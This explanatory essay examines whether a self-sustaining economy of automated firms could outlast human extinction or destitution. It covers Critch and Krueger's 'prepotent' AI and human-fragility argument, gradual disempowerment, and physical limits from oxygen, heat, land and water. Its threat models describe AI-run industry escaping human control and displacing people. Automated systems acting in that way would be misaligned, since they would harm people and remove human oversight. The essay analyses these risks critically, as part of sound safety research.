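# Could a machine economy outlast a collapse in human population or welfare?

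## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have described a future in which power plants, mines, chip factories and data centres keep running after the people who built them have died out or become destitute. Driverless lorries would carry ore to smelters, the smelters would supply factories, and the factories would make robots to repair the lorries and power plants. Little or nothing they produced would reach people. Whether such an economy could run, and whether one might arise, are questions of engineering, economics and politics. The answers depend on what one means by "economy", "collapse" and "outlast".

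*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes present-day economies as mainly a system of people producing for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and human labour goes into most of what consumers buy. The paper gives the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all help to produce, mostly for pay that they will spend on something else. In an economy of machines supplying machines, people would no longer be the workers or the buyers.

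### The machine economy and the human economy

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided industry into two parts in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). The *machine economy* consists of the industries needed, at some scale, to make and maintain machines. He lists mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The *human economy* consists of the industries that serve people and not machines, such as health care, farming, education, entertainment and environmental care.

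Under these definitions, an industry counts as part of the human economy only if machines have no use for it, but it belongs to the machine economy if machines cannot do without it, however many people it also serves. Electricity and water are the clearest examples of industries that serve both. Power stations supply homes and data centres, and waterworks supply homes and chip factories, which rinse silicon wafers in very pure water. Both are utilities, so both are on Critch's machine list, yet a city that lost them would soon be uninhabitable. Construction firms also build flats as well as factories, and freight trains carry grain as well as ore.

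Because of this overlap, an industry's survival is weak evidence that its human customers have survived. If half the households on a grid lost their supply and data centres bought the electricity those households had used, the grid could sell as much as it did the year before, and the change would not appear in figures for total output.

The words "at some scale" allow for a much smaller economy. A machine economy without commuters or holidaymakers would need fewer roads and no passenger aircraft, so its mines and steelworks could shrink a great deal and still keep the machines going. It would include some rubber plantations, because heavy tyres contain natural rubber, until someone finds a substitute. More importantly, as long as miners are people, mines depend indirectly on farms, clinics and schools, so the machine economy could separate from the human economy only once machines did the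 mining.

### What counts as collapse, and what counts as outlasting it

*Population collapse* means a large fall in the number of living people, sudden or slow, up to extinction. *Welfare collapse* means that most people are alive but cannot secure food, shelter, health or safety. Either can happen without the other. A much smaller population might live comfortably, and Kulveit and colleagues describe the reverse, an economy that appears rich by economic measures while the people in it struggle to meet basic needs. They distinguish this from a milder state in which people keep considerable wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy. That may be a serious loss, but it is not a collapse in either sense.

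A machine economy could outlast a collapse in three ways. It could run until something breaks. It could repair itself indefinitely, replacing every part that wears out, including the parts of the machines that make the parts. Or it could repair itself and also grow, adding mines, power stations and robots. Since the collapse could be in population or in welfare, there are six cases, and someone could reasonably answer "yes" to one and "no" to another.

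| | Population collapse | Welfare collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Runs until something breaks | A plague kills everyone. A solar farm goes on feeding a data centre until a cooling pump fails and nobody comes to replace it. | Pay no longer buys food, and the crew of a hydroelectric dam leaves to look for some. The turbines turn until a fault trips them. |
| Repairs itself indefinitely | Robots have to fit a new pump, and also make the next pump, the steel in it and the robots that fit it. | People with no better offer fit the pump for very little. The robots can be clumsy. |
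| Grows | Robots also have to find new ore, open new mines and build more chip factories. | Automated firms outbid people for land and energy, and expand on what they have bought. |

The columns differ mainly in labour, since destitute people can still do repairs. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this point in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. He imagines a society in which an AI system makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this would become possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He estimates that it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. If he is right about the order of events, a machine economy could survive a welfare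 collapse well before it could survive extinction, and the obstacle in the meantime would be more political than technical.

How fast and how far the population falls both matter. If a plague killed everyone next week, the machine economy would have to rely on the robots and spare parts that existed by then. If births fell for two centuries, firms could replace each retiring fitter with a machine. A 90% fall would leave roughly 800 million people, which is plenty of workers if they live near the right mines and know how to do the jobs. Extinction is the hardest case for a machine economy, and most of the literature is about that case.

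### From the "ascended economy" to self-sufficient AI

The idea developed over about ten years. In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described an economy of companies run by algorithms in *Ascended Economy?*. In January 2018 the economist Anton Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* presented a model in which machines produce only for machines. By September he was calling this a "machine-only" economy, in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*. In 2020 Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argued that people need far narrower physical conditions than machines do. In 2021 Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* imagined a "production web" of automated companies that need no outside input. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues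 described how people might gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. In January 2026 Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* proposed a milestone at which a population of AI systems could survive and multiply indefinitely without people.

Alexander's essay already contains much of the later argument. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The customer is a mother who buys a car to take her child to football practice. Alexander then imagines that an algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and business-running software replaces the chief executive. Each step raises profits, so an ordinary profit-seeking company might well take it. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm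 buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that haul raw materials. If the same thing happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run companies, which would sell to other algorithm-run companies. The economy would look from the outside as if it were growing, with new mines, new railways and new factories full of robots.

An ascended economy is primarily one whose production is no longer connected to what anybody wants, and it can arise without anyone dying. Alexander guessed that its first couple of years might not be so bad. Governments or charities could give every citizen a few shares in it. He thought the danger would come later, when companies at least as intelligent as people kept maximising shareholder value with no scruples except those someone had managed to program into them. He wrote that such a company might even be willing to destroy humanity if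 other parts of the ascended economy would take over as investors.

He also raised the obvious objection to his idea. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to companies that sold to people, and so on, so every chain of supply should end at a human buyer, and every chain of ownership at a human shareholder. On this view, a loop with no people in it could form only by accident, or because somebody rich wanted one. In his toy example of such an accident, one company uses steel to produce mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. The pair could carry on forever whether or not anyone else wanted steel. He admitted that he could not tell whether a whole economy might become a closed loop like this. He also suggested a slower route, in which a hundred layers of suppliers each drift slightly from what the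 layer below wants, until the last has little to do with any human purpose.

The steel example combines two conditions. Each company must be willing to accept the other's product as payment, which is a matter of trade. The two products must also be enough to make more of both, which is a matter of physics and engineering. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because a mining robot also needs motors, chips and electricity. A real machine economy would have to meet both, and evidence that it could meet one is not evidence about the other.

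### Possible and likely

Alexander did not expect this to happen, because he thought a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He expected something like an ascended economy only if AI arrived without a sudden leap to superintelligence and growth was fast. AI has so far spread through ordinary companies without such a leap, so this conditional forecast is now the more relevant one.

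His essay therefore gives separate answers to two questions, whether such an economy could run and whether events would lead to it. People who argue about the subject often confuse the two. Someone who thinks robots will never manage to make their own chips is denying that a self-repairing machine economy is possible, while someone who thinks voters would shut it down in time is denying that it is likely and could still agree that it would work.

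Judging whether a machine economy could outlast such a collapse takes different evidence from judging whether one is likely to. The evidence on possibility includes the range of conditions that machines tolerate, how long today's power stations would run without staff, and how many parts and skills an industrial system would have to supply for itself. It also includes models like Korinek's, which test whether an economy's accounts can balance without human buyers. The likelihood depends on how companies and states compete, who owns the machines, what governments tax and forbid, and whether the people who object can act on their objections. The speed of industrial growth matters to both, since very fast growth could damage the machines' own surroundings and would also leave people less time to respond.

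The order of events links the two questions. If people died out before the machine economy could repair itself, the machines would later stop too. A forecast that the machines will outlast humanity is therefore partly a forecast about whether self-repair or human extinction comes first.

The literature is much firmer on what could happen than on how probable it is. Critch and Krueger declined to estimate the chance that people would fail to survive AI that transformed the Earth and that they could not stop, writing that it depends on how much effort humanity puts into safety. Four years later, Critch gave a 50% chance that people gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, most likely after automation has spread to enough industries to sustain an economy without them. He called his forecasts conditional and asked readers to change the outcome if they could. The figure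 is one well-informed researcher's judgement, with no model behind it that others could check.

### AI and physical work in December 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, now do long pieces of software work, but people still do most physical work. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from March 2026, Cotra gave a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours for the successor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now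 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

AI progress is slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness matters because a machine economy would face many problems whose solutions can't be checked that way.

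The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots at work in factories in 2025, 9% more than the year before (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 of them that year, well over half in China. But a robot on a production line usually has a person nearby. Lee says that for most tasks, a simple machine can do 90% of the job if a human sets the box of parts beside it. Robots with arms and legs might take over the remaining 10%, but manufacturers are making them only in the thousands or tens of thousands, and Cotra concedes that they are not yet very useful. People still climb telephone poles to replace cables and go out to the mine when something there needs attention. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole chain,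 from mines to data centres, and count them.

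## Do people need conditions that machines do not?

For a machine economy to outlast humanity, something would have to kill people and leave the machines running. A new disease might do it, since human viruses don't damage power stations. In 2020, Critch and Krueger set out the human fragility argument, which concerns a more general cause. The side effects of industry itself could kill people if industry changed the Earth a great deal and nobody could stop it. Human bodies work only in a narrow range of conditions, and engineers can build machines that work far outside that range.

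### The human fragility argument

People need oxygen, liquid water, air and drink free of poisons, low radiation, a suitable air pressure and temperature, and complex food that they can digest. A large enough change in any of these would kill them. Machines already operate under the sea, in space and on Mars, but people can survive there only with machines that keep them warm and breathing.

Critch and Krueger call an AI technology *prepotent* if it meets two conditions. It must change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. And no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone on Earth agreed to try. Merely altering the form of the change does not count as stopping it.

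Under this definition, a prepotent technology need not be a single system or have superhuman intelligence in every field. A technology might become prepotent by doing science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, by copying itself and using up resources too fast for anyone to intervene, or by persuading nations to give up control of what they own. It might also consist of many automated companies. Critch and Krueger argue that if such companies could sustain and expand an economy without people, people would lose their bargaining power, and the companies together could be prepotent even though nobody had designed the whole. The side effects would then endanger people unless the leading companies coordinated to provide, or at least allow, something like social assistance and environmental protection for people whose work they no longer needed.

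Critch illustrated the two conditions in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He imagined a robot that sells very cheap solar panels door to door until fossil fuels are hardly needed and relations between states have changed. The robot would transform the world, but people could stop it by not answering the door, so it would not be prepotent. Dependence can make a technology much harder to stop. Critch thought humanity could probably give up electricity if everyone decided to, but only with great difficulty.

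A prepotent technology would keep changing many of the conditions the human body needs. The early changes might do no harm, but over time some would likely cross a limit, and permanently crossing just one would make the Earth unlivable. On this argument, each particular route to an unlivable Earth is improbable, but the chance that at least one occurs is much higher. Critch and Krueger summarize the reasoning in a thesis that begins, "Most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity." They conclude that a prepotent AI system would probably bring about one of those states if nobody had tried to make it safe. They add that coordinated effort would lower the risk, but that without a rigorous theory of human safety on a global scale, it is hard to say how large the risk is or how much of it would remain.

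### How the small risks add up

The step from many improbable routes to one probable disaster is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose people need *n* conditions, and condition *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of failing permanently over some period. People survive only if every condition holds. If the failures are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all the conditions hold is the product of their separate chances of holding. The chance that at least one fails is the remainder:

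P(at least one fails) = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

The list above has seven conditions, and freedom from deadly new diseases would make eight. If each independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The 5% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. With a 1% chance of failure for each condition, the result is just under 8%, and with a 0.1% chance it is under 1%.

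A long list of requirements does not by itself show that the risk is high. Anyone could lengthen the list by replacing "air free of poisons" with eighty separate poisons, and if each kept a 5% chance, the formula would give a 98% chance of disaster. Splitting a risk into parts does not increase the total danger, so each part should have a smaller probability. The argument needs evidence for those probabilities as well as for the length of the list.

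The links between the conditions matter too. In every row of this table, each of the eight conditions has a 5% chance of failing.

| How the eight conditions are linked | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 34% | About 1 in 26 billion |
| They fail only together | 5% | 5% |
| No two ever fail together | 40% | None |
| One safeguard protects all of them | 17% | About 1 in 12,500 |

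If conditions tend to fail together, it is therefore less likely that at least one fails, but much more likely that they all do. Which effect matters more depends on the condition. A permanent loss of oxygen would kill people even if everything else worked, but a failed harvest may not if ships can bring grain, banks can finance the purchase and the police can protect the warehouses. "One violation is enough" fits air much better than food, energy, finance or public order, where it usually takes several failures to kill people on a large scale.

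*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, distinguishes two ways in which several services can fail at once. They may share a weakness, as when a drought empties the reservoirs that supply both hydroelectric dams and farms. Or one failure may cause the next, as when a power cut stops the pumps that irrigate the fields. Two services failing at the same time therefore does not prove that one failure caused the other.

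Suppose energy and food each have an independent 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 9.75%, and the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Now suppose that losing energy raises the chance of losing food from 5% to 50%. The chance that at least one fails is still 9.75%, because a cascade can begin only after something has failed. But the chance that both fail rises to 2.5%, ten times what it was. Cascades are dangerous because they turn failures that people could have survived into combinations that they might not. They can also reinforce themselves. In an example from Sienicki and Sienicki, a breakdown in communications hinders the emergency response, which delays the repair of the communications.

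Connections can also protect people. A government that can close a polluting factory protects the air, the water and the harvest at once. In the last row of the table, a safeguard of this kind has a 90% chance of working. Each condition has a 1% chance of failing if the safeguard works and a 41% chance if it breaks down, so the average is still 5%. The overall risk is half what it would be if the conditions were independent, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the 10% of cases where the safeguard breaks down. Adding more safeguards helps only if they can fail separately. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that protections which look separate may rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information, and so fail together. For similar reasons, they warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding different catastrophes, and they give no numerical estimate of extinction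 risk.

### Could people keep such a technology safe?

Research on industrial accidents gives conflicting guidance on how far a few shared safeguards can be relied on. Critch and Krueger cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some systems are so complex that their operators cannot foresee how the parts will interact, and so tightly coupled that a fault spreads before anyone can contain it. Serious accidents should be expected in such systems, however careful the staff. If AI turned the whole world into such a system, catastrophic failure would be the normal outcome. Critch and Krueger contrast this theory with research on highly reliable organisations, which suggests that well-managed but hazardous operations can run for decades without an incident.

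They ask whether people could run prepotent AI indefinitely with the level of safety that the best of these organisations achieve. They don't answer, but they consider the attempt an unnecessary risk because people could instead build beneficial AI that people can stop.

Decades of safe operation at airports and power stations are weak evidence that the makers of a prepotent technology could keep it safe. The technology would have to stay safe for as long as it existed. With a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year, the risk is about 5% over 50 years and about 63% over 1,000. Reliable organisations are also reliable partly because someone can halt the work. Controllers can ground aircraft, for example, and operators can shut down a reactor. By definition, nobody could halt a prepotent technology, so its makers would have to get every lasting safeguard right in advance.

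Critch and Krueger do not rule out human survival. It requires staying within certain limits, they write, and the technology's creators might take enough care to have those limits enforced permanently. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch described a system that people cannot stop but that builds infrastructure for everyone's health and education, perhaps forever. He said he knew many people who wanted to build a powerful machine to protect humanity from itself. He understood their reasoning but thought the goal was very dangerous, because narrowly missing it would kill everyone. He preferred a world with many off switches, held by many people. If something destroyed half of humanity, he said, the other half would probably notice and act. He concluded that nobody should build prepotent AI at all.

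His co-author has since taken a firmer view of the danger. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) writes that extinction from AI is not guaranteed but could be more likely than not, either quickly, through a rogue system, or gradually, as people lose their influence. He calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. His short essay depends on his expectation that AI will surpass human intelligence in about five years. It adds nothing to the case about oxygen and temperature, so it does not further support the fragility argument.

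### What does "most future states" mean?

Any claim about "most" possible futures depends on how probable each future is assumed to be. For example, if the Earth's average temperature were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1,000 kelvin, almost every future would be lethal to people. If the likely values were all within a degree or two of today's, almost none would be, even though people's needs are the same in both cases.

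Critch and Krueger argue by analogy that an arbitrary prepotent AI system would probably be deadly, just as people would probably die on an arbitrary planet. They are right about planets, but the Earth's future is not a random draw from all possible planets. Industry starts with a habitable Earth and changes it gradually, so futures close to the present deserve more weight than the analogy gives them. The analogy does fit a technology whose effects are unrelated to the world it started in.

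The paper concedes that the danger depends on which kinds of prepotent AI people are likely to end up with, and that safety work can shift those odds. The fragility of the body is therefore not enough to determine how likely extinction is, even once a prepotent technology exists.

Critch was less guarded in the Future of Life Institute interview, where he said that almost every prepotent AI people could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, and compared the safe futures to a keyhole. He said that increasing the amount of almost any chemical element on Earth would kill people. The size of the increase matters, though. People have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half since the eighteenth century, and the population has grown greatly in that time, although enough carbon dioxide would certainly kill everyone. Critch thought that people who expected prepotent AI to be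 easy to align were confused, but he allowed that he might be the confused one.

A simpler argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from the research project AI Impacts, is similarly vague. It holds that AI will have very large effects and that large effects bring a greater chance of large risks. The list includes the reply that electricity generation also has enormous effects, compared with switching it off, yet few people consider power companies a threat to human existence. The fragility argument has a better answer to this reply, because it relies mostly on the word "unstoppable", and people could still turn the power stations off.

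The conditions for human life have held for as long as there have been people, and Critch and Krueger acknowledge that this can make them look easy to maintain. Elsewhere, they use a similar record to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. Because nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, they put the chance that it will do so in the next one at about 1% at most, using Laplace's rule for estimating the probability of something that has never happened. This is reasonable for nature because it works much as it did before, but it would not be reasonable for a new process that could change the air or water far faster than anything in the record.

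Owners, customers and laws have also sometimes kept industry within limits. In 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to ban production of the chemicals. Critch and Krueger give this as a reason for optimism. Their counterexample is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms together sent American share prices plunging within minutes. They also imagine that half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. If the businesses that sped up most were the polluting ones, they might quickly wreck the environment without anyone intending to. A 14-year response was soon enough for the ozone layer but would be too slow for damage that spread as fast as the flash crash.

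Laws and customers restrain industry only while it obeys the law and needs customers. A prepotent machine economy, which people could not stop, would be free of both restraints. The objection from ownership and regulation is therefore strong against the claim that industry is now drifting towards an unlivable Earth, but weak against the claim that a prepotent machine economy would be dangerous if it existed. The fragility argument concerns the danger after people have lost control, and does not show that they will lose it.

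Real industry is also worse for people than a random process would be, because it gives off heat, takes up land and water, and releases whatever is cheapest to release. Critch's later forecast, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, is closer to this description. He expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. Supporting that forecast requires evidence that automated industry would pollute, deplete resources or fight on a scale that reached everybody, rather than a count of possible futures. This is a more ordinary claim and easier to test.

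One commenter on the essay doubted that industrial change would have time to kill everyone. Most of the ways this commenter could imagine extinction within a decade involved someone deliberately or accidentally using a technology powerful enough to kill everyone quickly. An extinction that early would probably also come before the machines could repair themselves.

### Machines, economies and shelters

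A machine economy can run only in conditions where every machine it cannot do without works. The fragility argument instead compares people with machines as a class, which tolerate a wide range of conditions because it takes only one working machine to count a condition as tolerable. A rover works on Mars and a probe works on the seabed, but neither would last long in the other's place. Factories on Earth built both, and neither can make its own spare parts. Walls, filters and cooling systems widen the range of conditions in which a machine economy can run, but somebody or something has to build and power them.

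A machine economy that needs eight industries, each with an independent 5% chance of stopping for good, also has a 34% chance of failing. By this measure, it could be more fragile than humanity, because it might easily need more than eight industries, and people lived for a very long time without chip factories.

Critch and Krueger did not need to deny this, because their subject was human extinction, and their conclusion holds even if the machines break down afterwards. The machines would outlast people only if whatever ended human life left every essential industry running. Disease, crop failure and many poisons fit that description well, since machines do not eat, breathe or fall ill. Heat and drought fit it less well, because power stations and data centres need cooling and chip factories need clean water. Even a loss of oxygen would stop blast furnaces and gas turbines, though electric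 motors would still run. In each case, the size of the gap depends on how much bodies and equipment can tolerate.

Machines have one lasting advantage over people, because engineers can redesign machines but not human organs such as lungs. If rivers ran dry, for example, a working industrial system could replace water-cooled power stations with air-cooled ones. But redesign takes time and factories that are still running, so it helps much more against slow changes than sudden ones.

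People can partly match this by putting machines between themselves and their surroundings. They already spend months at a time in submarines, in Antarctic bases and on space stations, all of which depend on supplies from elsewhere. Critch accepted in the Future of Life Institute interview that people might survive a ruined Earth by living in a space colony. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that human populations live far apart, in different circumstances, and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone arguing that humans would go extinct has to explain why every population would die. Famine and disorder seldom reach everyone, but a change in the atmosphere would, so the physical half of the fragility argument bears on extinction more directly than a chain of failing services does.

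If only a few thousand people survived in sealed shelters, humanity would not be extinct, but nearly everyone would have died. An unsigned *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* notes that drawing the line at extinction leaves out some very bad outcomes. Farmers can feed eight billion people only in a far narrower range of conditions than a few people need to stay alive somewhere. A smaller change to the Earth would therefore be enough to cause a welfare collapse or a very large fall in population than to cause extinction, and it would do less damage to the machines.

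An industrial system that could still make computer chips on a poisoned planet could probably also make the air filters and greenhouses that people would need. Whether it did would depend on who controlled it and whether people had anything to offer in exchange.

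## How fast could industry make the Earth unlivable, and would machines cope?

Critch's 2021 production-web scenario lists farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air as resources that people need to survive and machines mostly do not. Heat, toxic pollution and radiation could also make the Earth unlivable. How soon industry could do this depends on how large each limit is compared with what industry uses today, and on how fast industry grows.

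World energy supply averaged about 19 trillion watts (terawatts, TW) in 2025, or just over 600 exajoules for the year, and was up 1.7% from 2024, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). At that pace it doubles every 41 years. Data centres' electricity use is growing much faster. It was 448 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and may reach 945 TWh by 2030, according to a United Nations University forecast reported in Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*. At that rate it would double about every five years, but data centres would still need more than 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world does now.

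Nobody knows how fast a fully automated industry would grow, so the table gives times for both rates. The thresholds for serious harm are approximate because most of these harms build gradually.

| | What people can bear | What equipment can bear | Serious harm | Time at 1.7% growth a year | Time if industry doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Few live where the air has much less than half the sea-level amount | Electric motors need none, furnaces and engines do | Loss of nearly half | Never, as the fuel runs out first | Never |
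| Heat from greenhouse gases | About six hours in fully humid air at 35 °C, at most | Outside air up to 40 °C with simple coolers, hotter with chillers | 6 °C of warming | 100 years | 25 years |
| Waste heat | As above | As above | 6 °C of warming | 370 years | 45 years |
| Farmland | About 16 million km² of cropland now feeds eight billion | Needs no soil | A tenth of cropland lost | 140 years | 17 years |
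| Fresh water | 1 to 4 litres a day to drink, far more to grow food | Some cooling needs almost none, chip making needs very pure water | Data centres use a tenth as much as farms | 250 years | 30 years |
| Toxic pollution | Varies with the substance | Salt, acids and sulphur gases corrode metal | Varies | No general figure | No general figure |
| Radiation | A sudden dose of 4 to 5 grays kills about half of those untreated | Ordinary chips often survive tens or hundreds of grays | Lethal doses over wide areas | Needs a war or accident | Needs a war or accident |

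### Oxygen

According to the Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the atmosphere holds about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles of oxygen, which is 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg. The energy sector released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Burning fossil fuel uses about 1.4 molecules of oxygen per molecule of carbon dioxide produced, so combustion removed roughly 36 billion tonnes of oxygen that year. That is 0.003% of the atmosphere's oxygen. At the same rate, the supply would last more than 30,000 years.

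Growth would shorten that time, but only until the fuel ran out. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, took 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon as an estimate of all the fossil fuel that people might ever extract. Burning it would use

5 × 10¹⁸ g ÷ 12 g per mole × 1.4 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ moles of oxygen,

or 1.6% of the stock. The pressure of oxygen at sea level would fall by 2.5 millimetres of mercury from its present 159. Moving about 130 metres uphill has the same effect. People live permanently at altitudes of up to about 5 km, where the pressure of oxygen is little more than half its sea-level value.

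Destroying the world's plants would not use up the oxygen either. If photosynthesis stopped and all the organic matter in vegetation, soils and permafrost rotted, the air would lose another 1.2% of its oxygen. People would starve, but they would still have enough oxygen to breathe. Rusting makes little difference, because iron only takes back the oxygen that smelters removed from the ore. Sedimentary rocks such as shale contain much more carbon, but very little of it is worth digging up.

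*Dynamics of atmospheric oxygen under anthropogenic stresses*, a conference abstract, is less reassuring. It reports an industrial use of oxygen that earlier budgets missed. This use is growing ever faster and already exceeds the loss from natural weathering. Exceeding weathering does not make it large, however, since Keeling and colleagues estimate that burning fossil fuels exposes buried carbon to the air at least 100 times as fast as nature does. They also reject an earlier projection of large oxygen losses because it extended a curve through recent measurements without allowing for the limited supply of fuel. Oxygen loss is therefore the weakest of the proposed routes to an unlivable Earth.

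### Heat

Burning that much fuel would overheat the Earth long before oxygen fell low enough to affect anyone's breathing. Keeling and colleagues describe a scenario in which burning about 70% of it raises carbon dioxide to about 1,200 parts per million, up from 410 in 2020, and warms the Earth by 5.2 °C.

In hot air, people lose heat mainly by sweating, so humidity matters as much as temperature. Physiologists combine the two in the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that can be reached by evaporation. In theory, a healthy adult at rest cannot survive long above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, reports that in some laboratory tests, people doing light activity began to overheat steadily at only 30 or 31 °C. Dry heat can kill at even lower wet-bulb temperatures, because people cannot sweat fast enough. In the model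 from *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, the hottest air an older adult can survive for six hours in the shade at 10% humidity is about 46 °C, which corresponds to a wet-bulb temperature of just 22 °C.

Early modelling suggested that the world would have to warm by 5 to 7 °C before the wet-bulb temperature passed 35 °C somewhere every year. Later models found that 3 to 4 °C could be enough around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia, according to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*. Climate scientists usually estimate that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by about 0.45 °C. People now release 41 billion tonnes a year from all sources, and the Earth has already warmed by about 1.4 °C. At that rate, warming would take another 250 years to reach 6 °C. It would take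 about 100 years if emissions grew by 1.7% a year, and about 25 if they doubled every five years.

A machine economy that burned no fossil fuel would still warm the planet, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Today's 19 TW, spread over the Earth's 510 million km², comes to about 0.037 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so waste heat would have to grow 64-fold, or double six times, to reach 1% of that, about 2.4 watts. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from the balance between incoming and outgoing energy:

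ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1]

*T₀* is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin, *Q* is the waste heat per square metre and *F* is the absorbed sunlight. If *Q* is 1% of *F*, or about 2.4 watts per square metre, the formula gives a warming of 0.7 °C. Balbi and Lingam consider such figures underestimates because the formula leaves out further changes in the atmosphere. For 1.2 watts, they calculated 0.36 °C with the formula, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The usual rule of thumb for carbon dioxide, about 3 °C for every 4 watts, would give nearly 2 °C for 2.4 watts. Greenhouse gases already trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, and waste heat would have to double six times to match that.

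After that, each doubling does much more damage. By the same formula, nine doublings would warm the Earth by nearly 6 °C, which Balbi and Lingam treat as a possible threshold for a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. Ten would warm it by about 11 °C, close to the 12 °C at which large regions might become uninhabitable for people and other mammals. Twelve would warm it by almost 40 °C, and the planet would be close to losing its water to space. If energy use doubled every five years, the tenth doubling would come only 20 years after the sixth.

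Most of the sunlight that falls on a ground-based solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. Only the light that the ground would have reflected counts as extra heat, whereas all the heat from a nuclear or fusion reactor is extra. Suppose black panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity cover ground that reflects 30% of it. For every 100 units of sunlight, the panels supply 20 units of electricity and the site absorbs 30 units more than before. That is 1.5 units of extra heat per unit of electricity, compared with three for a nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat to electricity. Over dark ground or sea, the extra heat would be much smaller.

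Solar power would run short of land before it caused much warming. Supplying the 1,200 TW that six doublings imply would take about 33 million km² of such panels, an area larger than Africa.

Machines can stand hot air better than people only if engineers design them for it. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a "dry" cooler, which blows outside air over pipes of warm liquid and evaporates no water. If the liquid can enter the computers at 45 °C, the cooler works reliably in air of up to about 40 °C. *How hot is too hot for people?* gives almost the same limit, 39.5 °C, for a lightly active young adult indoors at 50% humidity with little air movement.

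In more humid air, the person would overheat at a lower temperature, but the dry cooler would work just as well. Above 40 °C, the data centre has to switch on a chiller, as people switch on air conditioning, and both need a working power supply. But engineers can also let the liquid run hotter, since many chips work at 80 °C or more, whereas people cannot survive a rise of more than a few degrees in body temperature.

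### Farmland and fresh water

An industry that burned no fossil fuel would reach limits on farmland and fresh water before it reached limits on waste heat. Maus, Giljum and colleagues (2022) inspected satellite images for *An update on global mining land use* and found that mines covered 101,583 km² in 2019. Their total includes waste heaps and processing plants but misses some mines. Mining copper, which every electrical machine needs, takes up little of that land. *Machine learning-enhanced monitoring of global copper mining areas* puts the area of 1,313 copper mines at 7,267 km².

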